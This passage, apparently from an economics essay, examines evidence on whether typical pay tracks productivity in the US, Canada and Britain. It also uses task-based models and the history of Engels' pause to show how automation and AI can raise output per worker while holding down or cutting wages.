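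Until 2000, inequality among workers kept median pay down, and the labour share mattered little. Between 2000 and 2019 the two mattered about equally, so premises 3 and 4 both failed. In the late 1990s, average pay pulled away from the median faster than in any other period, but median pay also grew fastest then, because productivity was growing quickly and labour's share was rising.

### Why Feldstein found almost no gap

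Martin Feldstein concluded in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008) that American pay had kept up with productivity. From 1970 to 2006, output per hour in nonfarm business grew 1.9 per cent a year, or about 97 per cent in total, and average hourly pay grew 1.7 per cent a year, or about 83 per cent in total.

Two choices produce this result. Feldstein counted benefits because wages and salaries had shrunk from 89.4 to 80.9 per cent of total pay, growing 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than total pay. He also deflated pay by the price of what businesses produce, which rose 3.8 per cent a year, rather than by consumer prices, which rose 4.3 per cent. Using consumer prices lowers pay growth from 1.7 to 1.2 per cent a year.

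Output prices are the right prices to use in Feldstein's test of whether employers pay workers according to what they produce, because employers respond to the product wage. Feldstein accepted that consumer prices are appropriate for measuring workers' living standards.

EPI's data contain both results. From 1973 to 2014, net output per hour rose 72 per cent, average pay at output prices 63 per cent, average pay at consumer prices 43 per cent, and median pay at consumer prices 9 per cent. Feldstein compared the equivalents of the first two figures, and EPI compares the first with the last. Feldstein's evidence that premises 1 to 3 held roughly until the early 2000s is therefore compatible with EPI's evidence that premise 4 did not.

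Feldstein's conclusion has held up less well than the method. The data end in 2007, and the labour share fell several more points after that. Stansbury and Summers summarise 2016 work by Robert Lawrence, which found that average pay and net output per hour grew together until 2001 and then diverged. Even in Feldstein's figures, pay grew 0.4 points a year more slowly than productivity after 2000. Feldstein thought this might be a temporary result of recovery from recession or of capital deepening.

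### Divergence and delinkage

A growing gap between pay and productivity can mean two things for policy, which Greenspon and colleagues call divergence and delinkage. Divergence means that pay grows more slowly than productivity. Delinkage means that faster productivity growth no longer brings faster pay growth, other things being equal.

Suppose productivity grows 2 per cent a year and typical pay 1 per cent. After 40 years, productivity has risen 121 per cent and typical pay 49 per cent. Two different economies could produce these figures. In one, shrinking unions take 1 percentage point a year off typical pay growth whatever productivity does, so if productivity growth rose to 3 per cent, pay growth would rise to 2 per cent. In the other, employers raise typical pay by 1 per cent a year regardless of productivity, and any extra productivity growth goes to executives and shareholders. A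 policy that raises productivity would also raise typical pay only in the first economy.

To test whether pay is linked to productivity, economists need periods in which productivity growth changed. If pay growth speeds up and slows down with productivity growth, the two are linked, even if their levels have drifted far apart.

### How closely pay has followed productivity

Feldstein compared annual growth in average pay with growth in output per hour from 1947 to 2006. One extra percentage point of productivity growth came with 0.79 points of extra pay growth in the same year, and 0.94 points when the two previous years were included. But both series were in current dollars, so inflation moved them together and probably raised the estimates.

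Stansbury and Summers use inflation-adjusted series and examine typical pay as well as average pay. They measure productivity as net output per hour for the whole economy and deflate pay by consumer prices. They average growth over three years, because firms change pay infrequently and take time to notice that their workers have become more productive. They also control for the unemployment rate of people aged 25 to 54 in the current three-year window and the one ending a year earlier. High unemployment lets employers give smaller pay rises, and it also changes measured productivity if firms lay off their least productive workers first in a recession.

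Each coefficient in the table is the number of extra percentage points of pay growth that came with one extra percentage point of productivity growth. A coefficient of 1 means full linkage and 0 means full delinkage.

| Pay measure | 1950–2015 | 1975–2015 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Median | no data before 1973 | 0.73 | not estimated |
| Production and nonsupervisory | 0.84 | 0.53 | not estimated |

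All of these estimates are clearly different from zero. The estimate for median pay has a standard error of 0.16, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4 to just above 1. The range for production workers excludes 1, so their pay was linked to productivity, but less than one-for-one. Stansbury and Summers could not explain why the estimates for the two groups differ when their pay grew by almost the same amount over the period.

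These estimates come from very little data. The 41 overlapping three-year averages between 1975 and 2015 amount to about 14 separate three-year spans, only about six of them since 2000. For average pay since 2000, Stansbury and Summers estimated a productivity coefficient of 0.40 in their main version, 0.56 when they assumed that only this coefficient had changed, and 0.79 when they added a time trend. The link between productivity and average pay may have weakened after 2000, but the evidence does not establish by how much.

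The result for median pay is more robust. The coefficient stayed between 0.65 and 1.00 when Stansbury and Summers left out unemployment, added a trend, allowed each decade its own growth rate, or averaged over two, four or five years. It dropped to 0.33 only when they used single years, which probably leave too little time for pay to adjust.

They also looked at wages, without benefits, at ten points of the distribution. The coefficient was 0.60 for the median wage, and the others ranged from 0.18 at the 30th percentile to 0.69 at the 20th, with no consistent pattern from the bottom to the top. The coefficient at the 95th percentile, 0.30, was not clearly different from zero, so these estimates do not support the idea that productivity growth raises wages only for the highly paid.

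Stansbury and Summers used their estimates to compare causes of slow pay growth. If the ratio of average to median pay had stayed at its 1973 level while average pay grew as it did, the median worker would have earned about 33 per cent more in 2016. If the ratio of average pay to productivity had stayed constant, median pay would have been 4 to 8 per cent higher. If productivity had kept growing at its 1949–73 rate of 2.7 per cent a year, instead of 1.3 per cent, median pay would have been about 50 per cent higher. The paper gives 41 per cent, which seems to add up the yearly gains without compounding them. By these estimates, the productivity slowdown reduced median pay at least as much as rising inequality did.

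### Is technology behind the gap?

If new technology caused the divergence, by replacing workers or favouring the highly skilled, the gap should widen fastest when technology improves fastest. Stansbury and Summers tested this using productivity growth as a sign of technical progress.

| Per cent a year, United States | 1950–1973 | 1973–1996 | 1996–2003 | 2003–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in productivity | 2.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 1.15 |
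| Change in the labour share | +0.10 | −0.26 | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| Change in the ratio of average to median pay | no data | +0.71 | +0.39 | +0.92 |

In the boom from 1996 to 2003, the labour share rose and inequality grew slowly, which is the opposite of what the technology explanation predicts. But the comparison is sensitive to the choice of years. In EPI's data, the ratio of average to median pay rose 0.2 per cent a year from 1996 to 2003, but 1.1 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000. Dating the boom from 1995 to 2000 would suggest that inequality grew unusually fast during it.

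The regressions do not depend on such choices. Stansbury and Summers found no relationship between productivity growth and the ratio of average to median pay, with a coefficient of −0.01 and a standard error of 0.10. Even at the upper end of the range these estimates imply, technology that shows up in productivity growth would explain less than half of the rise in the ratio.

For the labour share, the coefficient was close to zero over the long run but −0.43 for 2000 to 2013, which fits theories in which technology began to replace labour around 2000. The effect almost vanished with five-year averages instead of three-year ones, so some of it may come from pay lagging behind sudden jumps in productivity. The results also did not support Karabarbounis and Neiman's theory that cheaper investment goods lowered the labour share. There was no relationship over the whole postwar period, and after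 2000 the relationship had the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts.

This is good evidence against the simple claim that faster innovation quickly increases inequality, but weaker evidence against technology as a cause of inequality in general. A new technique may take a decade to change which skills employers want, and a test based on three-year averages would miss that. Labour-augmenting progress and capital deepening also both raise output per hour but can push the labour share in opposite directions, so their effects on the share could cancel in the regression even if technology caused every change in it.

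### EPI's reply

EPI responded in late 2017 to the first version of the paper, which controlled for the change in unemployment but not its level. In that version, the coefficient for production workers was 0.6 both before and after the mid-1970s, which seemed to contradict EPI's claim that the link had weakened.

When EPI added the level of unemployment to the regression, the productivity coefficient for the later period fell to 0.5, and unemployment had a large negative effect on pay. Unemployment averaged about 1.8 percentage points higher in 1975–2014 than in 1950–1973, so the regression predicted slower pay growth in the later period regardless of productivity growth. The pay growth explained by neither factor also fell, from 2.5 per cent a year to about zero. When EPI left out the late 1990s, the coefficient for production workers dropped to 0.3 and was no longer clearly different from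 zero.

Stansbury and Summers' later version includes the level of unemployment, and its coefficient of 0.53 for production workers is close to EPI's, so little disagreement about the numbers remains. EPI argues that after the mid-1970s governments tolerated higher unemployment, let the minimum wage lag and did little to protect unions, and that these decisions held pay down while productivity pushed it up. Mishel and Bivens (2021), in *The Productivity-Median Compensation Gap in the United States*, attribute the divergence from 1979 to 2017 to employers' growing power over both white-collar and blue-collar workers. Stansbury and Summers also conclude that forces unrelated to productivity growth held down typical pay, but they do not name them.

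The two sides differ more about the future. Josh Bivens, EPI's director of research, suggests that Stansbury and Summers may think the suppression of wages after 1979 was a single historical episode, after which faster productivity growth should raise wages strongly again. EPI expects employers to keep finding new ways to hold pay down unless governments intervene.

EPI's reply gave a rough forecast that wages for most workers would grow about 0.2 per cent a year if productivity grew 1.5 per cent a year and unemployment stayed at its 1979–2015 average of 6.5 per cent. It also forecast that typical pay and productivity would move much closer together with unemployment below 5 per cent, stronger unions and higher minimum wages. Unemployment has been below 5 per cent most of the time since then. In EPI's updated series, pay grew 1.1 per cent a year from the end of 2017 to early 2026 and productivity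 grew 1.7 per cent. Pay growth was about 60 per cent of productivity growth, up from about 40 per cent from 1979 to 2017. This fits EPI's view that low unemployment matters, but a single period that includes a pandemic is weak evidence.

### A weaker link since the 1990s

Greenspon and colleagues repeated the American estimates with data up to 2019 and a different consumer price index. For 1973 to 2019 the coefficients were close to the earlier ones: 0.73 for average pay, 0.68 for median pay and 0.49 for production workers. For 1997 to 2019 they were 0.59, 0.33 and 0.05. The later coefficients for median and production-worker pay were not clearly different from zero, and statistical tests pointed to a break in the relationship for both.

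The coefficient is near zero partly because pay held up when productivity growth slowed. In EPI's earlier data, net output per hour at consumer prices grew 1.8 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007 and 0.9 per cent from 2007 to 2019. Production workers' pay grew 0.6 per cent a year in the first period and 0.7 per cent in the second, so the gap between productivity and pay widened more slowly in the second period, when the link was weak. Delinkage protects pay when productivity growth slows but deprives workers of gains when it speeds up, and the sample contains more slowdowns than accelerations.

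Measurement error could also make the estimated link look weaker than it is. Benefits are a growing part of total pay, and the figures for typical workers include benefits estimated from the national average, a method that may have become less accurate.

For Canada, Greenspon and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.47 for average pay from 1961 to 2019. The estimate for 1997 to 2019 was 0.28, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The coefficients for median pay were negative, but the Canadian figures for hours are poor and the researchers put little weight on these estimates.

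They suggest that the link is weaker in Canada because it is a small, open economy. Canada's exports and imports add up to more than 60 per cent of GDP, about twice the American figure, so world markets may set much of Canadian pay. To check this, they estimated the link between pay and productivity separately for eight regions of the United States. Most of the coefficients were around 0.5, well below the national figure and similar to Canada's. But people can move between American regions more easily than between countries, and this alone would weaken the link, because pay in a region where productivity lags would follow pay elsewhere.

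The comparison between the United States and Canada is also a reason for caution about using productivity as a guide to typical pay. From 1976 to 2019, net output per hour grew 1.3 per cent a year in the United States and 1.0 per cent in Canada, but median pay grew at about the same rate in both countries because inequality rose more in the United States.

### Britain and other rich countries

British data come closest to matching the Cobb-Douglas prediction for average pay. Teichgräber and Van Reenen (2022) found in *Have Productivity and Pay Decoupled in the UK?* that output per hour and average hourly employee pay, both adjusted for output prices, each grew 1.67 per cent a year from 1981 to 2019. But median hourly wages, adjusted for consumer prices, rose only 62 per cent, while productivity rose 87 per cent.

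| Part of the British gap, 1981–2019 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average wages rising faster than median wages | 14.4 |
| Benefits rising faster than wages | 8.4 |
| Differences between data sources | 3.4 |
| Consumer prices against output prices | −1.3 |
| Productivity against average pay | −0.1 |
| Total | 24.7 |

As in the United States, inequality among workers is the largest part of the gap. The benefits row is harder to interpret. Most of the growth in benefits between 2003 and 2013 came from employers' pension contributions, many of which firms made to fill deficits in old pension schemes. National accounts record this money as pay for current employees, but much of it went to people who had already retired or to a minority of current employees. Without these payments, average pay might not have kept up with productivity.

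The average also leaves out the self-employed, who grew from 11.8 to 15.7 per cent of British workers. Their average income, which mixes pay and profit, rose about 50 per cent after inflation, compared with 80 per cent for employees' pay. Teichgräber and Van Reenen attribute more than half of the difference since the mid-1990s to a growing number of people who work alone and earn little, and the rest to falling hours. When they included the self-employed and removed benefits, the British labour share fell by 3.5 percentage points.

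Average employee pay closely matched productivity over the 38 years as a whole, but their growth rates differed widely for much of that time. From 1981 to 1996 productivity grew 2.4 per cent a year and average pay 1.6 per cent. From 1996 to 2007 productivity grew 2.3 per cent a year and average pay 3.4 per cent. After 2007 both grew about 0.2 per cent a year. Forecasts of average pay based on productivity would have been far off in the first two periods.

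Stansbury and Summers estimated the link between average pay and productivity in the G7 countries. The coefficient was 1.55 in Britain, 0.95 in Canada, 0.88 in West Germany before reunification, 0.42 in Italy, 0.32 in France, 0.23 in Germany since 1993 and 0.20 in Japan. These estimates are fragile, because Greenspon and colleagues later got 0.39 for Canada from 1976 to 2019 using net output and different pay data.

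Stansbury and Summers also cite research by the OECD and others that finds median pay falling behind productivity in most member countries over the previous two decades. The common causes were a falling labour share and a rising ratio of average to median pay. Teichgräber and Van Reenen summarise work on household incomes that finds an especially large divergence in the United States.

Productivity appears to be a better guide to living standards when comparing levels between countries. Stansbury and Summers found a correlation of 0.8 between labour productivity and median household income, after taxes and benefits, in 34 OECD countries in 2007. Lawrence found that average manufacturing pay rose almost one for one with productivity across 32 countries. Rich countries are richer mainly because their workers produce more per hour, and these productivity differences outweigh any plausible differences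 in how countries share out what they produce. These comparisons do not show whether a country's typical worker will gain from the next 10 per cent of productivity growth.

### What co-movement can show about cause

The American estimates can rule out the most pessimistic view, that typical pay stopped responding to productivity altogether from the 1970s. If it had, a coefficient of 0.73 for median pay, repeated across many versions of the test, would be very unlikely. But the regression measures how pay and productivity move together, and the same coefficient could arise for several reasons other than productivity raising pay.

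Higher pay can raise productivity. If bakers become more expensive, owners buy better ovens and the least efficient bakeries close, so output per hour rises. A third factor can also affect both pay and productivity. EPI's test showed that much of the American link for production workers comes from a few years in the late 1990s, when unemployment was very low and productivity grew quickly. Controlling for unemployment removes part of this problem, but the unemployment rate is a crude measure of workers' bargaining position.

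Some estimates depend on a single event. In Britain, average pay growth was 3.2 percentage points a year lower after 2007 than in the decade before, and productivity growth was 2.1 points lower. Dividing the fall in pay growth by the fall in productivity growth gives 1.54, almost exactly Stansbury and Summers' British coefficient of 1.55, which covers roughly the same years. The financial crisis affected pay and productivity at the same time, and the regression cannot separate its direct effect on pay from its effect through productivity.

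Errors in counting hours also make the link between productivity and average pay look stronger, because the same hours divide both output and pay. If statisticians undercount hours by 1 per cent in one period, both output per hour and average pay per hour appear 1 per cent higher, which pushes the coefficient towards 1. Stansbury and Summers argue instead that these errors don't matter because the hours are shared. Median pay comes from a household survey and largely avoids this error. Its coefficient is about the same as that for average pay, so the error is unlikely to explain much of the link.

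The estimates also average over every source of productivity growth in the sample, including better schooling, new machines, improved management and workers moving to more productive firms. These sources need not affect pay equally. If future productivity growth came mainly from machines taking over work that people do now, the past coefficient could be far too high, and typical pay might not rise at all.

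## Automation of some tasks: how output per worker can rise while wages fall

A faster oven and a robot that replaces the baker both raise output per worker, but they affect pay differently. A production function with a fixed exponent on labour does not distinguish between them. To do so, economists describe production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Joseph Zeira used this approach in a 1998 growth model in which firms automate a task once wages are high enough to justify the investment. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) sets out a version in which automation means that machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before.

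### Production as a list of tasks

Suppose an economy's output depends on 100 equally important tasks, such as mixing dough, driving vans and keeping accounts, and that 1 per cent more of any one task adds 0.01 per cent to output. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. A unit of capital produces a units of a task, and an hour of work produces b units. Firms spread their capital, K, evenly over the machines' tasks and their hours, L, evenly over the people's tasks. Combining the tasks gives

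Y = (aK/β)^β × (bL/(1−β))^(1−β)

As long as β is constant, this is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour receives a share 1−β of output and the wage is (1−β)Y/L. Better machines for tasks that are already automated raise a. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation. If β is 0.4, a 10 per cent rise in a raises both output per worker and the wage by 3.9 per cent, as the textbook formula predicts. Extending automation to new tasks instead raises β, which changes the exponent itself and so violates premise 3.

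### One more task in a hundred

The effect on wages depends on how much cheaper the machine is. Let R be the cost of doing the newly automated task with labour, divided by the cost of doing it by machine. If w is the wage and r the return on a unit of capital, the task costs w/b per unit by hand and r/a by machine. Since w = (1−β)Y/L and r = βY/K,

R = (w/b) ÷ (r/a) = (aK/β) ÷ (bL/(1−β))

In logarithms, the production function is

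ln Y = β ln(aK/β) + (1−β) ln(bL/(1−β))

Differentiate this with respect to β, holding capital and hours fixed. Capital now has to cover more tasks and labour fewer, but those two effects cancel, which leaves

change in ln(output per worker) for each unit of β = ln R

The wage is 1−β times output per worker, so

change in ln(wage) for each unit of β = ln R − 1/(1−β)

The term ln R is the productivity effect. Automation makes output cheaper to produce, so more is produced and demand for labour in the remaining tasks rises. The term 1/(1−β) is the displacement effect. If people do 60 of every 100 tasks and one of those 60 is automated, they lose a sixtieth of their work, or 1.7 per cent, and the same number of workers must share the other 59 tasks.

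Suppose machines take over one more task in a hundred, so β goes from 0.40 to 0.41. If labour costs 1.5 times as much as the machine, output per worker rises 0.4 per cent and the wage falls 1.3 per cent. If labour costs ten times as much, output per worker rises 2.3 per cent and the wage rises 0.6 per cent. In both cases labour's share of output drops from 60 to 59 per cent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is good enough for firms to adopt but not much cheaper than the workers it replaces. A self-service till that saves a shop a little money might be an example. Such machines threaten wages more than highly productive ones do, contrary to what most people fear. But to raise wages at once with β at 0.40, a machine must do the task for less than a fifth of what labour costs, because R has to exceed 5.3. The threshold is 6.6 with labour's share at 53 per cent, as in the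 latest American figures, and would be 28 with a share of 30 per cent.

R can be above 1 only if something stopped firms from automating earlier. If they had been free to use machines wherever machines were cheaper than workers, they would already have automated every task up to the one where the two cost the same. Better machines would then lead firms to automate a few more tasks, where the saving is close to zero, and would also raise output in the tasks already automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the wage would rise in this case. The risk to wages therefore comes from new capabilities that arrive all at once, rather than from steady improvement in existing equipment.

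Cobb-Douglas assumes that tasks substitute for each other with an elasticity of one. Acemoglu and Restrepo also give an example with an elasticity of 0.7, in which automation lowers the wage whenever capital is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, though their formula gives 4.6 for the upper end. The American figure is about 3, which is within either range. With capital at 3 years of output, labour costs 2.5 times as much as machines in the marginal task, and automating another 1 per cent of tasks raises output per worker by 0.9 per cent and lowers the wage by 1.1 per cent.

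### After capital has adjusted

So far the amount of capital has been fixed, and automation makes it scarcer. When R is 1.5, the return on capital rises by 2.9 per cent, for example from 8.3 to about 8.5 per cent. Suppose that savers respond by supplying more capital until the return falls back to its original level.

Caselli and Manning give a short proof that workers must gain from a new technique if the cost of each unit of capital, r, does not change, at least in an economy with one good and one type of labour. Total wages equal output minus the cost of capital, or wL = Y − rK. A new technique raises Y with the inputs that firms already have. Firms then add capital until the last unit adds only as much to output as it costs, so that unit leaves total wages unchanged. With r unchanged, the whole gain goes to labour.

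In the task model, the gain from automation is Y ln R per unit of β, and the wage bill is (1−β)Y. The proportional rise in the wage is therefore ln R/(1−β) per unit of β. Output per worker is the wage divided by 1−β, so its proportional rise is larger by 1/(1−β).

| Effect of raising β from 0.40 to 0.41 | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1.5, capital fixed | +0.4% | −1.3% |
| R = 1.5, return on capital constant | +2.3% | +0.7% |
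| R = 10, capital fixed | +2.3% | +0.6% |
| R = 10, return on capital constant | +5.5% | +3.8% |

(These figures apply the formulas at β = 0.40. Allowing for the change in R along the way alters the largest of them by about 0.2 points.)

The wage now rises even with so-so automation, and it cannot fall, because firms automate only when R is above 1. But it no longer rises in proportion to output per worker. With R at 1.5, pay grows about 30 per cent as fast as output per worker, and with R at 10 about 70 per cent as fast. Someone who assumed that wages grow in line with output per worker would correctly forecast a rise but greatly overestimate its size. In Yango's model, too, better AI raises the wage but lowers the labour share.

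This is Simon's old result about technology and wages in a new setting. According to Digitopoly, Simon began with horses. When engines reduced the demand for horses, people bred fewer of them, but the number of workers does not shrink when employers need fewer. Once capital can expand freely, labour is the remaining scarce factor, so the gains go to labour. Simon allowed an exception for a method that needed so much capital that it ended up "pushing interest rates sharply upward".

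With several types of worker, Caselli and Manning prove only that at least one type must gain from new technology, and the others may lose. All of them gain if people can move freely between occupations, because relative wages then stay the same. They think free movement is a fair approximation over long periods, since employment has shifted enormously between occupations while relative wages have changed only modestly. But an older worker, such as a 55-year-old typesetter, may be unable to change occupation and could still lose. Their method also compares one steady state with another and leaves out the years in between.

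### When the return on capital stays high

The result depends on the supply of capital more than on the technology. If the return on capital rises, Caselli and Manning's equation gains a term:

gain to labour = extra output from existing inputs − capital × rise in its return

When R is 1.5 and capital is fixed, automating one more task in a hundred raises output by 0.4 per cent. But people who already own capital receive an extra 1.2 per cent of output through the higher return. Labour therefore loses the difference, nearly 0.8 per cent of output. Since wages are 60 per cent of output, this is the 1.3 per cent pay cut.

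Solow's growth model does not meet the condition either, because capital there settles at a fixed number of years of output, whatever the return. After the same piece of automation, capital per worker and output per worker both end up 0.7 per cent higher, but the return on capital stays 2.5 per cent above its old level and the wage is permanently 1.0 per cent lower. Capital per worker would have to rise 3.2 per cent above its level before automation to restore the old wage, and 4.8 per cent to restore the old return. Restoring the return would also require the country to save more, for example 28.7 per cent of its output instead of 28. This increase in saving is small because only one task in a hundred is automated, and automating twenty would require a large one.

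*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) develops this case into a theory of both wealth and wages. In its model, automation raises the return on wealth, which makes the rich richer and can leave wages stagnant. The harm therefore goes beyond a falling labour share, because owners of capital also earn more on each dollar they already had.

This is not necessarily an argument against automation. The Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, a set of slides on Caselli and Manning's work, points out that new technology would in that case be hurting workers "because of low not high investment". The remedy would be more saving or more capital from abroad, and fewer machines would make things worse. Krugman's worry that data centres are crowding out factories and houses is a version of the same problem, because it assumes that total investment cannot rise enough to pay for both.

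Caselli and Manning list two other exceptions. If robots need a scarce material, such as a rare earth, its owners may receive the gains instead of workers. Wages can also fall if new technology lets firms raise their markups, though Caselli and Manning regard this as a problem of competition.

### More capital, more automation

More capital helps workers in all of these examples, but Acemoglu shows that it can hurt them when technology responds to the amount of capital. In the simplest version, one firm designs everyone's technology and chooses how much to automate. Output per worker is (1−θ)k^θ, where k is capital per worker and θ is the extent of automation. Output is highest when 1−θ equals 1/ln k, so the firm automates more as k rises.

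When capital per worker rises from 4 to 6 units, the extent of automation goes from 28 to 44 per cent, output per worker rises 16 per cent, and the wage falls 10 per cent. The wage keeps falling until capital per worker reaches 7.4 units. It returns to its starting level only when capital per worker reaches 16 units, by which point output per worker has doubled.

This result requires that some firms choose the technology and others hire the workers. If each firm chose its own technology and workforce, with no effect on anyone else, extra capital would always raise the wage. The assumption fits software and robots, which a few suppliers design for thousands of customers, better than it fits a factory that builds its own equipment.

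Acemoglu reconciles the example with a century of rising wages by adding labour-augmenting technology, which the designer also chooses. Wages then grow in the long run. But a rise in the saving rate leads to more automation, which lowers the wage below its previous path. The wage also grows more slowly afterwards, because there is less to gain from making labour more effective. In Solow's model, a higher saving rate raises the wage. So although saving helps workers recover when automation makes capital scarce, it can hurt them when plentiful capital causes the automation.

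### Autor and Kausik's estimate, and a test of it

Autor and Kausik (2026) make a more optimistic argument in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They ask which labour share would give the highest wage in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale. Raising the share gives workers a larger part of output but may reduce output, so the wage-maximising share can lie between 0 and 100 per cent. They prove that this share depends only on capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above it, more automation raises wages while lowering labour's share. In the task model, this is the case where the productivity effect exceeds the displacement effect.

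They then estimate which side of the maximum real economies are on, using data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other rich countries from about 1995 to 2021. They find that in all twelve the labour share is too high to maximise the average wage. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the share (from 62 to about 61.4 per cent of output, for instance) raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share accounts for 16 per cent of wage growth since 1954. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly, which they estimate held back wage growth by about 6 per cent.

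The estimate depends on the unit in which they measure capital. Near Cobb-Douglas, their formula for output per hour is

ln(output per hour) ≈ ln A + (1−λ) ln k

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour. Lowering λ by 0.01 then raises output by 1 per cent of ln k. But the logarithm of a quantity with a unit changes when the unit does. The American estimate implies that k averaged about 180 over the period, which is in dollars of capital per hour of work. If the same capital is counted in hundreds of dollars, k is 1.8, and in thousands it is 0.18, whose logarithm is negative. The table applies their formula, with their estimate of the elasticity of substitution and a labour share of 62 per cent.

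| Unit of capital | Capital per hour of work | Effect on the wage of a 1 per cent fall in the labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18,000 | +5.7% |
| Dollars | 180 | +2.4% |
| Hundreds of dollars | 1.8 | −0.6% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.18 | −2.0% |

The calculated effect of the falling labour share on wages changes sign at a unit of about $36, although every row describes the same economy. In hundreds of dollars, the same formula implies that the falling share reduced American wage growth by about 4 per cent instead of adding 16. Re-estimating the elasticity of substitution in the new unit would not preserve the conclusion unless the estimate were below 0.1, far lower than almost any other. The unit of labour matters in the same way, and counting work in years instead of hours would make the calculated effect of automation on wages even more favourable.

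Holding A constant while λ changes is a problem because A converts capital and hours into output, and that conversion depends on the exponents. The task model avoids this because it includes a, the amount of a task that one unit of capital can do. If capital is counted in thousands of dollars, a becomes a thousand times larger and R stays the same. Autor and Kausik's model has no such term. Their American figure amounts to assuming that automation cuts the cost of a task by a factor of more than 200, whereas wages fall in Acemoglu and Restrepo's examples when the factor is only 1.5 or 2.5.

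The theorem is sound for any given family of production functions, and a lower labour share can go with higher wages. But the claim that the twelve countries are on the favourable side of the maximum is unproven. Establishing it would require evidence on how much cheaper machines are in the tasks they take over. Autor and Kausik also note that their argument does not apply if the labour share fell because firms gained market power, which is one of the leading explanations.

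### New tasks

If automation only ever raised β, labour's share would have been falling towards zero for centuries. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this has not happened because people also create new tasks that they do better than machines. Many people now work as software testers or physiotherapists, jobs that hardly existed in 1900.

Suppose a new task done by people replaces an old one done by machines, at two thirds of the cost. Output rises by 0.4 per cent, and the wage rises by 2.1 per cent because labour now does one more task in a hundred. If machines meanwhile take over another task with R at 1.5, the two changes together raise both output per worker and the wage by 0.8 per cent, even with capital fixed. The labour share stays at 60 per cent. A steady labour share could therefore result from automation and new tasks happening to offset each other, and an economist looking only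 at the totals would mistake this for a Cobb-Douglas economy with a constant exponent.

In a 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how automation and new tasks each affected labour demand in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced it by about 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these effects from changes in each industry's labour share, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital, and treated falls as automation and rises as new tasks. A fall caused by higher markups would also count as automation, so the 0.70 per cent figure is probably too high.

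### Who loses, and how much

An average wage hides most of what automation does to pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups: those whom AI can replace, those who can build AI as well as do other work, and those in neither group, such as nurses. In its model, labour produces the AI, so builders' pay rises with demand for AI, while replaceable workers' pay falls with the price of AI.

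The equations can be applied to an invented economy of 100 workers who all earn the same at first. AI can replace 40 of them, 10 can build it, and 50 can do neither. Making AI takes equal spending on the replaceable workers and the builders. If AI becomes twice as productive as it was when firms first found it worth using, output rises 10 per cent. The builders' pay rises 175 per cent, the replaceable workers' pay falls 31 per cent, and the other 50 workers' pay rises 10 per cent. All income in this model is wages, so average pay rises exactly as much as output per worker, even though 40 of the 100 workers earn less. Premises 1 to 3 hold for the economy as a whole, but premise 4 fails.

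The American evidence is similar. In a 2022 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth. They estimated that 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the wage structure since 1980 came from relative wage losses among groups that had done routine work in fast-automating industries. The groups that had lost the most tasks also had the slowest wage growth. They estimated that automation lowered the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8 per cent, and those of women without one by 2.3 per cent.

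The estimates of relative losses rest on comparisons between groups, which the data show fairly directly. Estimating the absolute losses requires a figure for the productivity effect, and Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that automation cut the cost of a task by 30 per cent. That corresponds to an R of about 1.4, so the automation in their estimates is so-so by assumption. A larger saving would shrink the absolute losses or turn some of them into gains.

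Robots provide a more direct test. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American areas whose industries adopted robots at different speeds between 1990 and 2007, and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. These figures include an estimate of how much other areas gain from cheaper goods, which the comparison cannot measure. Seventeen years may also be too short for the capital adjustment that Caselli and Manning's argument relies on.

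The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* treats technology as a distraction from the weakening of workers' bargaining position. Some of the groups that lost routine tasks also lost union coverage, so the two explanations are hard to separate, and both may be partly right. But EPI's view explains why pay fell behind fastest for the groups most exposed to automation only if bargaining power also weakened most for those groups.

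### Engels' pause

The British industrial revolution is the longest episode in which machines may have caused pay to fall behind output per worker. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen named this lag "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 per cent and real wages 123 per cent. By 1900, output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and real wages were about 2.5 times theirs, so wages had mostly caught up.

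Allen's explanation resembles the case in which capital is slow to adjust. New machinery raised the demand for capital, and only the owners of capital saved much. The profit rate doubled between 1800 and 1840, profits took a larger share of income, and owners reinvested them. Once capital had caught up with the technology, wages rose faster than output. If this is right, the long-run result held, but not within the lifetime of someone who started work in 1790.

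Historians disagree about the size of the pause, mainly because they disagree about prices. Allen used Charles Feinstein's wage and cost-of-living figures, which show little improvement in real wages before the 1840s. Gregory Clark's series shows faster growth, and Allen has defended the more pessimistic estimates. Nicholas Crafts later used newer estimates of British output and reached a different conclusion about the cause. Crafts found that output per worker outgrew the consumption wage, but the product wage kept up with it in the medium term and the labour share changed little.

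On Crafts's reading, workers lost because the things they bought, above all food and housing, became more expensive relative to the things they made. Britain was getting better at making cloth but not bread. The gap would then come from the price term in the accounting identity, and better machines would not have lowered labour's share. Allen's figures alone cannot show which account is right, because a wage deflated by the cost of living falls behind output per worker in both. Choosing between them requires a reliable series for the labour share, but the British national accounts for 1780 to 1840 are reconstructions from scattered tax, wage and trade records.

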